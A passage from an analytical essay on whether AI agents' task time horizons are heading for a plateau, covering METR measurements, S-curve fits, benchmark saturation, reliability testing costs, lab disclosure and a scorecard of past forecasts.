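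The tasks have to be new each year, because developers may train on old ones. But this year's tasks may be harder than last year's. Testers can correct for that by also running last year's best model on the new tasks, if its developer still offers it.

The comparison has to use employees doing their own jobs. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents' success rates with those of the people METR timed, and estimates that agents will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives the human rates little weight because it thinks the participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The participants succeeded on only a little over 20% of twelve-hour tasks, so an agent could beat them and still be a poor substitute for a bookkeeper.

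"Month-long" also needs a definition. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. Moving one company to a new accounting system would therefore be a better test of month-long work than closing thirty small companies' books one after another, because an early choice in the move can cause trouble weeks later.

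### Why a plateau would be hard to see coming

An S-curve looks like exponential growth at first and then levels off below a ceiling. The simplest kind, logistic growth, follows the equation

dH/dt = r × H × (1 − H/K)

H is the horizon, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while the ceiling is still far away. The doubling time at any moment is

(ln 2 / r) / (1 − H/K)

Suppose ln 2 / r is 3.6 months, the doubling time reported in November:

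| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Doubling time | Months since it was at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | 0 |
| 25% | 4.8 months | 6 |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 11 |
| 75% | 14.4 months | 17 |
| 90% | 36 months | 23 |

(These are speeds at a given moment. A horizon that has reached half its ceiling will never actually double again.)

Growth goes from nearly full speed to almost nothing in under two years, and the early signs are small. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months), with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 5.3 months. Doubling times of 3.6 and 4 months both fall within that interval.

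If the ceiling is 400 hours and the horizon is now 40, the S-curve gives 104 hours after six months and an exponential gives 127. After eleven months they give about 190 and 330, which still differ by less than a factor of two, while the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon alone spanned a factor of 12.

Fitting an S-curve to the existing data doesn't settle whether there is a plateau. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted one to METR's original results and dated its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, to 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the longest time horizon then was a little over an hour and a half, so the fit implied a ceiling of three to four hours. METR had already published a figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper's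 data ended with an earlier model. Opus 4.6 then reached about twelve hours.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but they measured the error in raw time. A ten-minute miss counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as for GPT-5, so the newest few models largely determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and they offered their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast. *Position*, the version of their paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, still places the inflection point in the past.

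They also make a better argument, which doesn't depend on that fit. They treat an agent's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When gains from one method slow, another method can provide new ones, so the total looks exponential until the last curve flattens. A smooth trend therefore doesn't guarantee further growth, which depends on the next breakthrough arriving in time. Their fitted version stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. That trend gives roughly five hours for July, far below the work week reported in November, so this date was wrong too, though the argument could still be right about a later one.

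The four curves Moss presents in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* differ on whether and when models will reach a 50% horizon of one month. The curve that levels off almost never reaches it. The other three reach it by May 2029 at the latest, according to their 95% intervals, which Moss considers too narrow. At the current pace, models would reach it around the middle of 2027. Reaching it would rule out the particular ceiling in the first curve, while failing to reach it by the middle of 2029 would count against the other three.

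People who know nothing about the cause of a trend can use its age to estimate how long it will last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend of age a has a chance of a/(a + t) of lasting another t years. If the AI trend began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two years. But this estimate depends on the starting date, and rises to nearly one half if the present trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024. The essay's historical examples are more persuasive. Forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing.

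### No scale with equal steps

Whether a chart shows a plateau can depend on the units of its vertical axis. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Measured in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (5.3 to about 12) was larger than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, it was a little over one, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Nobody has shown that either unit measures ability itself.

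The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem in a less obvious form. It assumes that a model of capability C gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α at 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Those sizes come from the choice of curve rather than from observations of the models. Lewis considers this a minor problem, since other curves would give much the same overall picture.

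He is more worried that people design benchmarks to tell the current models apart. If AI progress slowed and each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising as before. The index would reveal the slowdown only if every benchmark had the same curve shape, which is doubtful. The acceleration since 2024 in both the index and METR's horizons might therefore come from a measurement error they share. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fit each measure well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain in any case.

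An employer can avoid much of this by counting the errors that someone has to fix and the hours spent fixing them. Ten errors are twice as many as five, however "capability" is defined. The value of each improvement still depends on the job. As Lewis points out, an autopilot is useless until it almost never fails, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs is valuable even if it rarely succeeds. Unsupervised bookkeeping is closer to the autopilot in this respect.

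### Full tests and rare failures

If agents already solve 95 of a test's 100 tasks, the next generation can gain at most five points. If those five tasks are broken, it will gain nothing, however much it has improved. Testers can check whether the tasks are broken by giving them to employees. If the employees fail too, the problem is probably in the test.

New tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress. METR released its enlarged set of tasks on 29 January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated.

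High reliability also takes many runs to demonstrate. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. It therefore takes about 300 flawless runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%, or 473 runs if one of them fails. Showing a rate under 0.1% takes about 3,000 flawless runs.

The 300 runs have to cover different examples of the job, not repeat one task, because agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. For month-long jobs, having people do each example once would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of one person's work. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR pays, this would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. A firm that already audits thousands of monthly accounting closes could get the evidence far more cheaply from its own records.

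Disappointing results on a small benchmark, even from two releases, are equally weak evidence for a plateau. No model has met Epoch's employee standard on any of its eleven tasks, but a model that met it 24% of the time would still fail all eleven about one time in twenty. Testers need about 900 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 85%.

### Changes that labs don't disclose

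The hypothesis concerns current architectures, but outsiders can't always tell which architecture they are testing. In August 2025, specialists had to guess whether GPT-5 used a new pretrained model. Ge and colleagues couldn't divide progress into more than two parts because too little is publicly known about how the leading models work.

Even privileged access solves only part of this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which would also be true of details about an important change to the network.

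If a lab released a model without disclosing that its weights changed during use, the model's success would seem to refute the plateau hypothesis when it was evidence that a new architecture was necessary. A sceptic could also explain away any success by supposing that the lab had secretly changed the architecture. An auditor could resolve both problems by answering two yes-or-no questions: whether the network is still a transformer, and whether its weights stay fixed in use. METR was already free to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so publishing these two answers seems feasible.

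### Experiments that separate the causes

A flat chart wouldn't reveal why agents had stopped improving. Controlled experiments could, and researchers have already run parts of them.

The tools, memory and checker in a harness can each be on or off, which makes eight combinations. Running one model on the same jobs in all eight would show what each part contributes and whether the parts depend on one another. For example, a memory might help only when a checker removes false notes from it. Earlier studies mostly changed one part at a time, on different tasks. If none of the combinations helped much, the likely cause would be the model's own judgment.

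*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks with their written reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, and horizons measured this way have doubled about once a year since 2019. The horizons METR measures now double more than three times a year. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that most of the recent growth comes from what models do with extra text and tools. A plateau in what models can do without them might therefore have little effect on agents for some time.

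**Making the same task longer.** Suppose an agent closes the books of one subsidiary correctly 90% of the time. By the compounding formula, it should close two similar subsidiaries correctly 81% of the time and eight 43% of the time. A steeper fall would suggest that the growing context makes each step harder. Testers could check this by clearing the context after each subsidiary to see whether the extra failures disappear. A gentler fall would suggest that the agent repairs some errors, or that its failures cluster in subsidiaries with unusual books.

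Researchers could train a transformer and a network whose weights keep changing as it works, using the same data and computing power, then give both agents six months of work at the same firm and let the transformer keep notes. If the transformer's error rate were the same in the sixth month as in the first while the other agent's fell, that would show that fixed weights are an obstacle to learning on the job. The comparison would favour the transformer at first, because engineers have spent years tuning transformers. Repeating it with models of several sizes would show whether the gap between them grows or shrinks with size, though only a few companies could afford to test the largest.

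### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, but not by the same amount.

| Forecast | Made | Record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis: agents become useful for only "marginally more tasks" | March 2025 | Wrong for well-specified software |
| Ruthenis: reinforcement learning won't generalise much beyond easily checked work | March 2025 | Undecided |
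| Greenblatt: horizons double every 170 days | August 2025 | Too slow, by a factor of about two |
| Cotra: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Too low, with about 40 hours reported |
| Ge and colleagues: the inflection point has passed | February 2026 | Wrong for that period |
| Cotra: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | Probably too high |

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. This was partly right about pretraining, which does seem to be giving weaker returns, but reinforcement learning more than made up for it in software. Ruthenis also expected competing views to lose their plausibility by the end of 2025, and they clearly didn't. Ruthenis wrote that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics, and recent results are strong enough that this exception may soon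 apply. The forecast about reinforcement learning matters most for office work, but it is hard to score because it has neither a number nor a date.

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his forecast to one doubling every 170 days, with a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. From GPT-5's revised horizon of 3.6 hours, that pace gives about 20 hours by October 2026, half the reported figure.

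Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that agents would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That forecast is still open. A 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon between 4 and 13 hours, depending on the assumed curve. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach a month between late 2027 and mid-2028.

Cotra similarly overcorrected. Her January median of 24 hours was too low by about three months of progress. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, which so far looks too high by about five months of progress. The January forecast is currently the closer of the two, though the November figure is imprecise and newer models may do better.

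Forecasters who expected faster progress also have a mixed record. A commenter on tdko's post noted that one curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Two months later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only a little over one hour. Yet *AI 2027* was too cautious about how soon AI would speed up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now makes progress at the company 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the scenario, and as recently as August even their most aggressive model gave it less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

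Anthropic's own forecast can soon be checked. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The agents that outsiders have tested still fall well short of that level in work that needs judgment.

On software tasks, forecasts that extended the trend missed by about one doubling, while the S-curve with a ceiling of three to four hours missed by more than three doublings. This is a good reason to distrust a predicted slowdown based only on the shape of past data. It is weaker evidence about office work, where few equally precise forecasts have reached their target dates.

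Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, their forecast will look too fast, but this will be evidence for a plateau only if agents have also stopped improving.
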